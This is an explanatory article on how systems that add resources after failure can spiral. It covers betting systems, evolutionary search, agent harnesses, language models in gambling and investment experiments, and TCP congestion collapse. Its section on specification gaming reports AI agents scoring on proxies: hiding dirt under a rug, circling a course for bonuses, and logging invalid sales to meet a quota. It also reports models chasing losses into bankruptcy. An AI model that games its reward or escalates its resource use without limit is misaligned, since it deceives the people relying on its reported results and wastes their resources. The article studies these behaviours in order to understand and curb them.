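# Escalation after losing: how learning agents that respond to failure by adding resources can spiral

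## How a response to losing can feed itself

Escalation means committing more resources, such as money, force, computation or helper programs, in response to failure. A gambler who bets more after a loss is escalating, and so is a program that sends several more requests when the first gets no reply. This is often sensible, because a larger effort may succeed where a smaller one failed. It becomes a problem when the larger effort also fails and that failure triggers another increase. The amount committed then depends more on how many times the system has failed than on what the task is worth.

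"Escalation" also has two related uses. Organisational researchers have written since the 1970s about "escalation of commitment", which *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) describes as persisting with a failing decision because of what one has already invested in it. That phrase includes a motive, but a system can escalate without any memory of the resources it used earlier. In work on automation, escalating a decision means passing it to a person, as in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026). "Hand-off" is a clearer name for this, because it ends the system's own attempts instead of enlarging them.

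### Agents, rewards and training

Some escalating systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others learn to escalate through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, represents this policy as a function that takes the agent's internal state and returns an action. The environment then returns a single number, called the reward, which training aims to make large.

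The training update changes an agent's behaviour based on its experience. The agent's policy contains adjustable numbers called parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an agent acts, receives a reward for the resulting state, and uses that reward to adjust the parameters. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the same scheme to language models. The model is the agent, its response to a question is the action, and the environment is an evaluator, most often a second model that imitates human ratings.

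Effort can rise over two timescales. A policy can raise its effort from one attempt to the next while its parameters stay fixed. Updates to those parameters can also raise its typical effort over thousands of attempts, even if effort doesn't rise within any single attempt.

### The loop and its arithmetic

An escalating system goes round a loop. A loss, meaning a round that ends in failure by the system's own measure, triggers the rule; the rule raises the level, the amount committed per round; and the next attempt, made at the new level, ends in a win or in another loss. (The "loss function" of machine learning is something else, the quantity that training makes small.)

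Some evolutionary algorithms show a very simple version of this. These programs search for a solution by making randomly altered copies of a candidate and keeping the best. *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) includes a scheme that doubles the number of copies after every generation without improvement and returns to a single copy after a success. That reset is a brake, which here means anything that halts or reverses the increase.

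To see when such a loop runs away, call the level x. Multiply x by g after a loss, where g is greater than 1, and by d after a win, where d is usually less than 1. Suppose that each round is a loss with probability q, whatever happened before. Because the changes multiply, it is easier to follow the logarithm of x, which goes up by ln g after a loss and changes by ln d after a win. Its average change per round, the drift, is

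q ln g + (1 − q) ln d.

If the drift is above zero, the level grows over time, and if it is below zero, the level shrinks.

If g = 2, d = 1/2 and q = 0.6, the system doubles its commitment after a loss, halves it after a win and loses six rounds in ten. Fifty rounds bring on average 30 doublings and 20 halvings. The halvings cancel 20 of the doublings, and the remaining ten raise the commitment to 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, times its starting level, even though the system wins four rounds in ten and cuts back after every win.

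The figure of 1,024 describes a typical run, but results vary widely with luck. With 27 losses instead of 30, the level ends only 16 times higher, and with 33 it ends 65,536 times higher. The mean over many runs is about 20 million, because a few unlucky runs dominate it. *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio* derives this as a general property of quantities that grow by random multiplication, whose median follows the drift of the logarithm while their mean grows faster. Anyone who must bear the consequences of the worst runs should therefore consider more than the typical run.

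The values of g and d set the loss rate above which the level drifts upward. With equal steps, that threshold is one half. The one-fifth rule, a well-known setting in evolutionary search, has a much higher threshold. In *The 1/5-th Rule with Rollbacks*, Bassin and Buzdalov (2019) study a version in which the program divides the population size by a factor F after a success and multiplies it by the fourth root of F after a failure. Four failures undo one success, so the population size drifts upward only when the program fails more than four times in five.

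The same spiral can occur when wins, rather than losses, trigger larger bets. *Survival probability in reactive gambling* (Guha Roy, Peres and colleagues, 2025) analyses a gambler who doubles the bet after a win and halves it after a loss, so bets tend to grow if the gambler wins more than half the time. A gambler who starts with more than twice the first bet has some chance of never going broke if the probability of winning each round is below one half, and no chance if it is one half or more. Winning more often therefore makes ruin more likely. Good odds in each round don't protect a gambler whose bets tend to grow, because the bets keep pace with the fortune until losses wipe it out.

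### When adding more helps, and when it does not

The simple model holds q fixed, but a system escalates to change q. The main question in any real case is whether escalating does change it.

If a higher level makes the next loss less likely, the loop can settle. Evolutionary search is again the clearest case, because more copies give more chances to find an improvement. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) gives this as the reason for adding copies when successes are rare, and saving computation as the reason for removing them when successes are common. Kaufmann, Larcher and colleagues (2022), in *Self-adjusting Population Sizes for the (1, λ)-EA on Monotone Functions*, analyse a program that divides the population size by F after a success and multiplies it by the s-th root of F after a failure, for a user-chosen s. On a logarithmic scale with base F, the size falls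 by 1 with the probability of success, p, and rises by 1/s with probability 1 − p. The expected rise and fall balance when p equals 1/(s + 1). The size drifts towards the level that gives this success rate, because smaller populations succeed less often and tend to grow, while larger ones succeed more often and tend to shrink.

Settling does not guarantee that the task gets done. A large s sets a low target for the success rate and so keeps the population small. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that for large enough s their program needs exponential time on every function in a broad class. They also cite a related algorithm whose chance of success never exceeds about 0.31, however large the population. If the target is higher than that, no population size can reach it, and each shortfall leads to further growth. The loop can therefore continue even when adding resources raises the success rate,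 if the rate levels off below the target.

Where adding more makes no difference, q stays constant and the simple model applies. The level follows the drift, and the system uses more and more resources for the same odds. Something close to this happened when Bassin and Buzdalov moved their algorithm from the easy test problem it was known for to problems on which large populations help less. The rule raised the population too fast, and on one set of problems with 6,400 variables the program without a tight upper limit became slower than a basic method that makes one altered copy at a time. Two changes helped. One was an upper limit on the population that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The other was a rollback, which repeatedly returns the population to its last successful size during a long run of failures and lets each new climb go on slightly longer than the one before.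 The rollback reduced speed by about 10 per cent on the easy problem, where the original rule had worked well.

A higher level can also make the next loss more likely. For example, when a language model retries a task, the record of the failed attempt usually stays in the context, the text that the model reads before its next step, and the errors in it can spoil the new attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this contamination mathematically and derives that clearing the context before each retry reduces the number of attempts needed. When a higher level makes losses more likely, x has a tipping point instead of the target it had when a higher level helped. Below the tipping point, the system wins often enough for x to drift back down, and above it, the system loses so often that x drifts up, which raises the loss rate further. Such a system can look stable for a long time until a short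 run of bad luck pushes x past the tipping point.

### Caps, prices and other brakes

The reset after a success and the rollback limit escalation from within the rule itself. A designer can also let the system stop and report failure. For learning agents, the two most important measures are the cap on resources and the penalty for using them, which work differently.

A cap is a fixed upper limit on the level, set from outside. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which deals with programs that run a language model repeatedly until its work passes a check, defines a budget as a set of declared, finite ceilings, including a maximum number of attempts. It also separates an exhausted budget from a completed task in the program's records, since reaching a ceiling doesn't show whether the work is complete. A cap limits the damage but doesn't change the drift, so a level that was already rising will rise to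 the cap and tend to stay near it.

Suppose a win earns a reward of R, and each unit the agent commits subtracts a penalty of c. An extra unit then raises the expected reward only if it lowers the probability of a loss by more than c/R. If R is 100 and c is 1, it has to lower that probability by more than one percentage point. If c is zero, any reduction raises the expected reward, however small. With no penalty, training also does not discourage a habit of adding units that have no effect.

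A penalty on resource use is hard to set because the designer has to guess its size. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a fixed penalty sets the trade-off between two goals but not the level the system will reach, so finding an acceptable penalty often takes several full training runs. They recommend explicit constraints, which are closer to caps, wherever a requirement is not negotiable. A penalty works better when nobody knows in advance how much effort a task deserves, because resource use can then still vary with what it achieves.

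### Where the escalating rule sits

The same loop can sit in four different places, and the place decides who could have noticed it and what would change it.

Escalation after failure is easiest to see in a harness, the ordinary program around a language model that gives it tools and sets its budgets. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists handling failures and deciding when to stop among a harness's tasks. A retry rule in a harness is a few lines of code that anyone can read, but its effect may be hard to see. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness in which one layer tries a request three times inside each of six rounds run by another layer, so a single failure can produce 18 requests. Some harnesses have no limit at all. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports that an automatic scan of 6,549 agent projects found 74 potential endless loops, including retry loops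 without a cap. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and 2026 in which agents in real use overran their budgets, though such a list can't show how often this happens.

An agent can also learn this rule during training, if adding resources after a failure brings reward. The model's parameters then produce the behaviour, and the surrounding code does not show it, so researchers have to find it by watching what the agent does after it loses.

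In a training update, the increase happens between versions of the agent. If the update rule makes larger commitments more likely after a batch of failures, each version commits somewhat more than the last, even if no version reacts to a loss while running.

Finally, the loop can arise between two opponents. When one side adds resources, the other loses and adds more in response, which makes the first side lose in turn. If each side aims to stay 10 per cent ahead of the other, both will escalate without limit, though either would stop once it was 10 per cent ahead of an opponent whose resources stayed fixed.

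Only the trained policy and the training update involve learning in the strict sense. A harness may contain a learned model, but a programmer wrote its retry rule. Two opponents can each keep adding resources in response to the other even if both follow fixed rules.

Testing a model alone may therefore miss the loop. Barkett and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini play an executive dividing $20 million between two divisions. Acting alone, it gave the division it had backed earlier an average of $4.65 million after bad results and $14.41 million after good ones, the opposite of escalation. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials. The result comes from one model and one business case, and the copies were partners rather than opponents.

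### Specification gaming

Escalation is easy to confuse with specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective as written without doing what its author wanted. In one example from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a boat circled a race course collecting bonuses and never finished. The paper attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to the gap between the true objective and the proxy, the stand-in measure that training rewards.

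None of these definitions involves a loss. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example in which a simulated robot could either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor could not distinguish the two. When its reward consisted only of the sensor's reading and some guidance towards the dirt, the robot covered two patches and delivered none. The robot had not failed beforehand; covering was the easier way to score. A shortfall can still prompt gaming. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model that is short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter can log invalid sales.

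Escalation requires a loss, but it can happen even when the objective has no loophole to exploit. An agent rewarded only for problems it has actually solved may learn to work longer after each failure, because working longer solved more problems in training. Given a problem with no solution, it may keep adding effort without ever cheating.

Escalation and gaming overlap when the objective doesn't penalise the resources an agent adds. Escalation of this kind can fairly be called a form of gaming, since the designer surely did not want unlimited use of resources, but it needs a different repair. Osei penalised the robot for every patch it covered and for dirt still undelivered at the end. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two patches of four, though it had also trained for longer and with demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the change.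 That penalty targets a way of cheating, but an agent that escalates under a sound measure of success isn't cheating, so the designer has to penalise the effort itself, including effort that would have solved the problem.

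## Staking more after a loss: betting systems and language models with money

Gambling is a simple setting for studying escalation because the level is a sum of money and a larger stake does not improve the odds. A coin is as likely to come up heads for a $500 bet as for a $1 bet, so the loss rate q stays fixed as the stake rises.

### The martingale

The martingale is a betting system in which the bettor doubles the stake after each loss and returns to the first stake after a win. If the bets pay even money, as on a coin toss, the first win recovers the losses and adds a profit equal to the first stake. A bettor who starts at 1 unit and loses three times is down 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units, so winning the next bet, at 8 units, leaves a profit of 1 unit.

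Suppose that the coin is fair and the bettor has 1,023 units. That pays for exactly ten stakes, from 1 unit to 512. The bettor loses everything only after ten losses in a row, which has a probability of 1/1024, and otherwise wins 1 unit. The expected gain is

(1023/1024) × 1 − (1/1024) × 1,023 = 0.

The system produces many small wins and a rare large loss, which cancel exactly on average. The danger is easy to miss because about 61 per cent of bettors with this much money would get through 500 runs without losing ten times in a row. Doubling the original 1,023 units takes 1,023 successful runs, and the chance of completing them all is about 37 per cent, compared with a 50 per cent chance of doubling the money by staking it all on a single toss.

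Other ways of varying the stake do no better. If bettors lose an average fraction e of each unit staked, a bettor with limited money has an expected loss of e times the expected total staked, whatever rule sets the stakes. Although e is zero for a fair coin, it is positive in a casino, so a system that leads people to stake more in total also raises their expected loss.

With unlimited money, the bettor would be certain to win eventually, but the stake needed has no finite average. Let the first stake be 1 and multiply it by g after each loss. A run contains exactly k losses before the win with probability qᵏ(1 − q), and the winning stake is then gᵏ. The expected winning stake is therefore

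(1 − q)(1 + gq + (gq)² + (gq)³ + …).

If gq is below 1, this sum equals (1 − q)/(1 − gq). Once gq reaches 1, the terms stop shrinking and the sum is infinite. Doubling on a fair coin is exactly at that threshold, because 2 × ½ = 1. A run one loss longer is half as likely but leads to double the stake, so every run length adds half a unit to the average.

The same threshold applies to bets with other payouts. If a winning bet returns m times the stake, a bettor who wants to recover all earlier losses plus a fixed profit has to multiply the stake by g = m/(m − 1) after each loss. In a fair bet, the probability of losing is q = (m − 1)/m, so gq is 1. With worse odds, gq is above 1. A recovery system therefore has a finite expected stake only when the odds favour the bettor.

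A win resets the martingale's stake completely, whereas in the drift model a win only scales the level down. This reset keeps the typical stake small, even though the average stake is infinite.

### Six language models at a slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models $100 each to bet on a simulated slot machine. Bets won 30 per cent of the time and paid three times the stake. Each dollar staked returned 90 cents on average, so the best choice was to stop at once. The researchers fixed every bet at $10 in half the games and let the model choose each bet, between $5 and $100, in the other half. The model could stop before any bet. They also varied the prompt, using every combination of five additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint of a hidden pattern, the payout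 and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games for each combination under each betting rule, which made 19,200 games in total.

A model that doubled its stake after each loss, starting from $5, would soon run short of money in this game. Four losses in a row (probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24) would cost $75, leaving $25 when the next stake was $80. A player who did this and stopped after the first win or the fourth loss would stake $35.52 on average and lose a tenth of it, $3.55. With a threefold payout, multiplying the stake by 1.5 after each loss is enough to recover earlier losses, but gq is still 1.5 × 0.7, or 1.05.

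All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own stakes. The table gives Lee and colleagues' figures for the share of games that ended in bankruptcy and the average total staked per game.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 stake | Bankrupt, chosen stake | Total staked, fixed | Total staked, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 0.00% | 21.31% | $17.93 | $128.30 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 0.00% | 6.31% | $25.56 | $82.30 |
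| Gemini-2.5-Flash (Google) | 3.12% | 48.06% | $58.44 | $176.68 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.00% | 20.50% | $51.49 | $483.12 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (Meta) | 0.44% | 72.31% | $90.11 | $569.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | 0.00% | 5.44% | $37.89 | $182.13 |

Losses mostly rose with the total staked, as expected from the arithmetic. Claude-3.5-Haiku lost an average of $4.90 per game with fixed stakes and $51.77 when it chose its own, about a tenth of what it staked in each case.

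These bankruptcy rates alone do not show that the models chased their losses. A player with $100 who bets $10 a round cannot go broke in fewer than ten rounds, and every model averaged fewer than ten rounds under the fixed rule. Models that chose their own stakes could also bet much more. Of the 769 games in which Gemini-2.5-Flash chose its stakes and went bankrupt, 320 ended on a single large first bet, before any loss could have prompted an increase.

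Lee and colleagues therefore ran a further comparison with the same maximum bet under both rules. In one group of games every bet was the maximum, and in the other the model could bet any amount up to it. They tested the two GPT models and Gemini-2.5-Flash at maximums of $10, $30, $50 and $70. Averaged over the three models, the bankruptcy rate was still higher when the models chose their stakes, by 7.3 to 45.3 percentage points depending on the maximum. At $70, Gemini went bankrupt in 62 per cent of games when it chose its stakes and in 20 per cent with fixed stakes, even though its average bet was smaller when it chose.

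That comparison rules out the higher maximum as the whole explanation, but the prompt and the length of play also influenced the result. These games used all five additions to the prompt; with the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule. The models also played longer when they chose their stakes. When the researchers counted only bankruptcies within the first $100 staked, the gap was 4 to 14 points, compared with 24 to 53 points over whole games, so most of the difference came from staking more money in total.

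### Raising the stake or playing on

To separate the effect of choosing a stake from the effect of being able to change it, Lee and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B under three betting rules. The model went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when the experimenters set its stake at $70, in 5 per cent when it chose a stake of up to $70 once and had to keep it, and in 85 per cent when it could choose a new stake of up to $70 every round.

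The researchers conclude that letting the model choose its stakes raises bankruptcy because it allows loss chasing, which means choosing a new stake after a loss. Their figures are clearer evidence that the model kept playing more often when it had a choice. It bet again after its first loss in 18 per cent of games with the experimenters' stake, 45 per cent with a stake it named once and 100 per cent with a stake it could revise. The average game lengthened from 1.0 round to 1.9 and then 15.9, while the average bet fell from $67.80 to $36.60 and then $30.90. The rules partly explain this. A model that lost a fixed $70 bet had $30 left and had to stake all of it to play on, whereas a model that could revise its stake could continue with a small bet.

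The total amount bet rose much more clearly than the size of each bet. A model can lose everything through repeated moderate bets without following anything like a martingale, and limiting the size of each bet would do little to prevent this.

The study's direct measure of loss chasing is the bet as a share of the remaining balance. When models chose their stakes, this share rose by an average of 58 per cent after a single loss and 28 per cent after a single win, with any falls counted as zero. Under the fixed rule it rose by 10 per cent after a loss because the balance had shrunk. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this mechanical effect, which can be large. A model that bets $30 out of $100, loses and bets $30 again has raised the share by 43 per cent without raising the stake.

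After a win, the same effect works in the opposite direction. Winning a $30 bet lifts the balance from $100 to $160, so the share rises only if the next bet is above $48. The 28 per cent rise after wins must therefore come from larger bets, while much of the 58 per cent rise after losses may not. In dollars, the evidence that stakes rise after a win is at least as strong as the evidence that they rise after a loss. Some of the four closed models, which users can reach only through their makers' services, raised their bets after wins, while others kept betting whatever the result.

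The models' written reasoning gives some support to the loss-chasing account. In five of the six models, phrases about recovering losses were 4.8 to 17.7 percentage points more common after a loss when the model chose its stakes. The researchers counted these phrases with a keyword search that no human readers had checked. A model can also mention recovering losses without betting more to do so. One reply by GPT-4.1-mini recommended a $5 bet, the smallest allowed, as a way to recover losses gradually.

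### Goals, odds and instructions

The prompt had a large effect on how the models played. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues let the same six models either leave with their money or take one of three gambles each round, ranging from frequent small wins to rare large ones. In the version for the two open-weight models, LLaMA and Gemma, whose parameters anyone can download, every gamble lost 10 per cent of the stake on average. Across all six models, the bankruptcy rate was about 36 per cent when the prompt told the model to set itself a target and about 19 per cent when it did not. Telling the models to maximise reward had no clear effect on its own.

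The models often raised their targets during play, so a target did not reliably give them a point at which to stop. Counting only goals stated outright, they raised them in 25 to 37 per cent of games with the target instruction and almost never without it. A target above the current balance also gives a model that has lost money a reason to keep betting. At a balance of $66, Claude-3.5-Haiku wrote that it was aiming for at least $100 and needed $34 more. The instruction's effect on bankruptcy varied widely between models, from an increase of 33 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini to a statistically uncertain 0.3 points in Gemma-2-9B.

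Letting the models choose their stakes mattered less in this second game than it had on the slot machine. At a given maximum stake, it tended to lengthen play without sharply raising the bankruptcy rate. The maximum had the largest effect. With fixed stakes, bankruptcy rose from 5.8 per cent at $10 to 46.5 per cent at $70.

Telling the models the odds reduced bankruptcy only a little in the slot-machine games. Because bankruptcy rose with the number of additions to the prompt, Lee and colleagues compared prompts of equal complexity. Bankruptcy rates were 5 to 8 points lower with prompts that gave both the chance of winning and the payout. Telling the models directly that the game lost money on average, and that stopping at once was best, had a much larger effect. When the models could choose stakes of up to $70, this statement reduced bankruptcy from 32 to 2 per cent in Gemini-2.5-Flash,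 from 15 per cent to zero in Gemma-2-9B, and from 82 to 47 per cent in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of the two open-weight models, meaning the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. They subtracted the average activity in rounds with unusually cautious bets from the average in rounds with unusually bold ones. Adding this difference during play raised the share of its balance that each model bet, and removing it lowered the share. The boldness of a bet therefore depends in part on internal activity that researchers can identify and change. Because the difference came from bold betting in general, it does not isolate a response to losing.

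### Staw's experiment and its language-model version

Staying with a losing slot machine resembles escalation of commitment, which organisational researchers study. Barry Staw published the founding experiment in 1976. According to Barkett and colleagues, who adapted it for OpenAI's o4-mini, participants made a series of business investments. Some had made the first investment themselves, and Staw varied whether it turned out well or badly. Participants wrote their names on each page of the case materials to strengthen their sense of responsibility. They were most likely to escalate when they had made the first decision themselves and it had gone badly.

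In the adaptation, o4-mini puts $10 million into one of two divisions and learns how that division performed over five years. The model then divides $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor made the first choice. The paper reports 6,500 trials across its four studies.

Working alone, o4-mini moved money away from the failing option, giving it an average of $4.65 million when the model had made the first choice itself (the figure given earlier) and $5.18 million when it had inherited that choice. Responsibility therefore slightly reduced the amount, the opposite of the effect Staw found. One reason for caution is that the scenario follows a much-cited experiment and keeps its first decision in 1967, so the model's training text may have included the case and the lesson usually drawn from it.

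The researchers also cast the model as an adviser to an executive who proposed to reinvest in the same division. In 500 trials after bad results, the model never supported this plan. It supported the plan in only 5.6 per cent of trials even when the division had done well, which suggests that it was generally reluctant to endorse reinvestment and was not responding to failure.

Two copies of the model escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials when they acted as peers, but in 46.2 per cent when one copy made the decision and the other only advised. All 500 discussions concerned a failing investment that the model was responsible for. Both kinds of pair exchanged three rounds of messages, so the number of rounds can't explain the difference between them, though it may explain some of the difference between the pairs and the model acting alone.

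It is unclear how much money the peers committed. The paper lists the average share going to one division, consumer products, as 0.462 for pairs with a hierarchy and 0.992 for peers, which are the same figures as the escalation rates. It then gives 0.487 as the average for all 500 discussions, although two groups of almost equal size with those averages would give about 0.73. The paper classed peers' decisions as escalation far more often, but these averages cannot establish how much the amounts of money differed.

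In the last study, Barkett and colleagues cast the model as a finance executive who had championed a now declining division for more than two decades. The executive's stock options depended on that division, and the prompt added a divorce, a child's college fees and a threatened job. The model gave the division an average of 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget. The researchers compared this with an even split, not with the same scenario without the personal pressures, so the result can't show which detail mattered. An executive with those stock options also has a selfish reason to fund the division, regardless of its past losses. The study therefore shows that a prompt can lead this model to favour a declining division, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model tends to escalate after losses.

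Other work has found that models persist without such an elaborate story. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on bias in language models, cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned money already spent, even though the expected returns favoured stopping. That conflicts with how o4-mini behaved on its own, though the difference could come from the models or the wording of the tasks.

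### Why a loss might lead to a larger risk

Staw's finding points to self-justification, in which people put more money into a failing choice because abandoning it would mean admitting they were wrong. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers a different explanation. According to Dubedy's summary in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. *CogBias* credits Glen Whyte with applying this idea to escalation of commitment in 1986.

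In a common form of prospect theory, a gain of x has the value x^α and a loss of x has the value −λx^α. The exponent α is usually below 1, so each additional dollar matters less than the one before. The factor λ measures loss aversion; when it is above 1, a loss weighs more than an equal gain.

Suppose a person who has lost $20 can stop or bet another $20 on a fair coin. If their reference point is still the starting balance, stopping means a loss of $20, and betting means breaking even or losing $40. With α = 0.5, stopping has a value of −4.47λ and betting a value of −3.16λ, so the person bets. If the reference point has moved to the current balance, stopping is worth zero and the bet offers a gain or a loss of $20, so anyone with λ above 1 declines. The theory predicts loss chasing only while the reference point remains the starting balance.

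Self-justification requires the person to have made the losing decision, whereas prospect theory requires only that they still measure the loss from the old reference point. Neither explanation fits o4-mini working alone, which withdrew money from the failing division whether or not it had chosen that division. The slot-machine results are weak evidence against self-justification, because letting LLaMA name its own stake once made it responsible for the size of the bet but raised bankruptcy by only three points.

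A model could also escalate because it imitates people. Barkett and colleagues suggest that language models may absorb human biases from the text they learn from. Lee and colleagues tested a narrower kind of imitation by putting a sample game in the prompt, with either cautious or escalating bets. Of six combinations of closed model and betting rule, only Gemini-2.5-Flash, when it could choose its stakes, responded clearly, going bankrupt in 52 per cent of games after the escalating example and 21 per cent after the cautious one. An error in the samples made escalation look somewhat more profitable than it was. The test is also weak evidence about habits a model acquired in training.

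Dubedy reports a pattern resembling prospect theory in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the role of a poor person with $50, the model played a slot machine for an average of 37.4 rounds, compared with 1.1 in the role of a rich person with $10,000. But the model was also instructed to take calculated risks as the poor character and to avoid unnecessary risk as the rich one. Those instructions alone could explain the difference, and the poor character had not lost anything when play began.

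Wang, Liu and colleagues estimated α and λ directly in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026). They gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, 90 choices between a certain amount and an even-odds gamble, and compared them with 747 people. GPT-4.1 gambled more than the earlier models and about as often as the people did. Its estimated λ was below the neutral value of 1, so losses weighed no more than gains. This makes a model readier to accept bets that could either win or lose money, but it does not predict loss chasing. In the example of the $20 loss, λ multiplies the value of both options, so the choice depends only on α, which did not differ significantly between versions.

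All these gambling and investment experiments used models released before 2026. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from poker. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers gave one player fewer chips and left the rest of the table unchanged, most models became more cautious. Most also entered fewer hands when the compulsory bets rose for everyone, although Gemini 3.1 Pro, already the most cautious, barely changed. This counts against a general tendency to gamble harder when money is short. But the researchers assigned the smaller stacks, so the players had not reached them by losing. By the logic of prospect theory, a player who starts with little has no earlier balance to win back.

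## Sending more into a congested network: the 1986 collapse and retry storms

A computer that responds to a lost message by sending more can make further losses more likely, because the extra traffic has to pass through a link that is already overloaded. This differs from a gambler doubling the stake, which doesn't change the odds of the next bet.

Computers send data over the Internet in small units called packets. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender keeps a timer. If the timer runs out before an acknowledgement comes back, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again.

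Suppose a link can carry 100 packets a second and the computers using it send 110. The router in front of the link stores the surplus in a queue, so every packet waits longer. When the wait exceeds their timers, the senders resend packets that are still in the queue. The link then uses part of its capacity to carry duplicates. New data gets through more slowly, more timers run out, and the senders add more copies. Once the queue is full, the router discards any further packets that arrive, and the senders resend those too.

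### The collapse of October 1986

*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes the first of a series of "congestion collapses" on the Internet. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels found that the TCP software in Berkeley's version of Unix had contributed to the drop.

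One fault was the timer that told senders when to resend a packet. The TCP specification suggested waiting twice the average round trip, the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement. Jacobson calculated that this was long enough only while the network ran at up to 30 per cent of capacity. Delays become longer and more variable as a network fills, and he expected round trips to vary by a factor of sixteen at 75 per cent of capacity. Senders therefore sent duplicates of packets that were merely late, adding traffic to a network that was already congested.

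Another fault was that the old software started connections by sending a full window at once, meaning all the data a sender may have in transit before it must wait for an acknowledgement. In one recorded connection, this burst overflowed the queue and set off continuous resending. The connection used only 35 per cent of the available bandwidth for new data and sent some of its data five times.

### Cutting back after a loss

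Jacobson's remedy included a better timer that accounts for variation in round-trip times, and a rule called exponential backoff. Each time a sender has to resend the same packet, it multiplies its waiting time, for example from one second to two, then four, then eight, which reduces the traffic it sends.

Jacobson also made the window shrink after a loss. The sender restarts with one packet, climbs quickly back to half its previous window and then adds only about one packet per round trip, because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover. He models the load in one interval as N + γL, where N is new traffic, L is the load in the previous interval and γ is the fraction left over, including resent packets. If γ is above 1, the queue grows exponentially, so senders have to cut their traffic by a constant factor, since cutting it by a fixed amount each time would be too slow.

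TCP reverses the martingale by halving its window after a loss and adding one packet after a successful round trip. If the network loses a small fraction p of packets, a sender with a window of w packets loses about pw of them per round trip. Each loss halves the window, so losses shrink it by about pw²/2 packets per round trip. This balances the gain of one packet when pw²/2 = 1, or w = √(2/p). The window settles near 14 packets at a loss rate of 1 per cent and near 7 at 4 per cent, so more failure leads to less traffic.

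The same rule tends to even out the shares of senders that lose packets at the same time. Suppose two senders have windows of 12 and 4 packets on a path that holds 16. After a loss, they halve their windows to 6 and 2, then each adds one packet per round trip until the path is full again, at 10 and 6. After the next cycle they have 9 and 7.

Jacobson tested the window rules with four simultaneous transfers over one link. Without the rules, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and useful data filled only 75 per cent of the link's capacity. The rest carried copies of packets that had already arrived or were about to. The senders were offering 25 per cent more than the link could carry, but it would still have delivered useful data at its full rate if they had resent only the packets that the router discarded. With the new rules, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the link ran at capacity.

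### Retry storms

Modern online services can have the same problem with requests instead of packets. A user's request may pass from a browser to a frontend server, then to a backend and a database, and each program may have its own rule for retrying failed requests. Engineers call the resulting surge of repeated requests a retry storm.

*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes a backend that can serve 10,000 requests per second and rejects any beyond that. A frontend sends it 10,100 new requests per second and retries each rejected request after a second, up to ten attempts in all. The backend soon receives 10,200 requests per second, then 10,300, and fewer of them succeed at the first attempt.

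The limit of ten attempts eventually stops the growth. Let f be the share of attempts that the backend rejects, and suppose that it rejects new and repeated requests equally often. The backend can't serve 100 of every 10,100 requests, so in a steady state that share must fail all ten times. This gives f¹⁰ = 100/10,100, so f is about 0.63 and the load is 10,000/(1 − 0.63), or about 27,000 requests per second. An excess of 1 per cent has raised the load to 2.7 times capacity, and 100 requests per second still fail, as many as would have failed without retries.

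That calculation assumes that rejecting a request takes no processing time. In practice, a server may use much of its processing time on requests it will not complete, or it may crash and shift its load to the other servers. The service can then complete fewer requests as retries increase.

When several layers retry, their attempts multiply. In another of Google's examples, the browser, the frontend and the backend each try four times. If the database fails every time, the browser sends 4 requests, the frontend turns them into 16, and the backend sends 64 to the database. The same multiplication produced the 18 requests from one failure in the language-model harness mentioned earlier.

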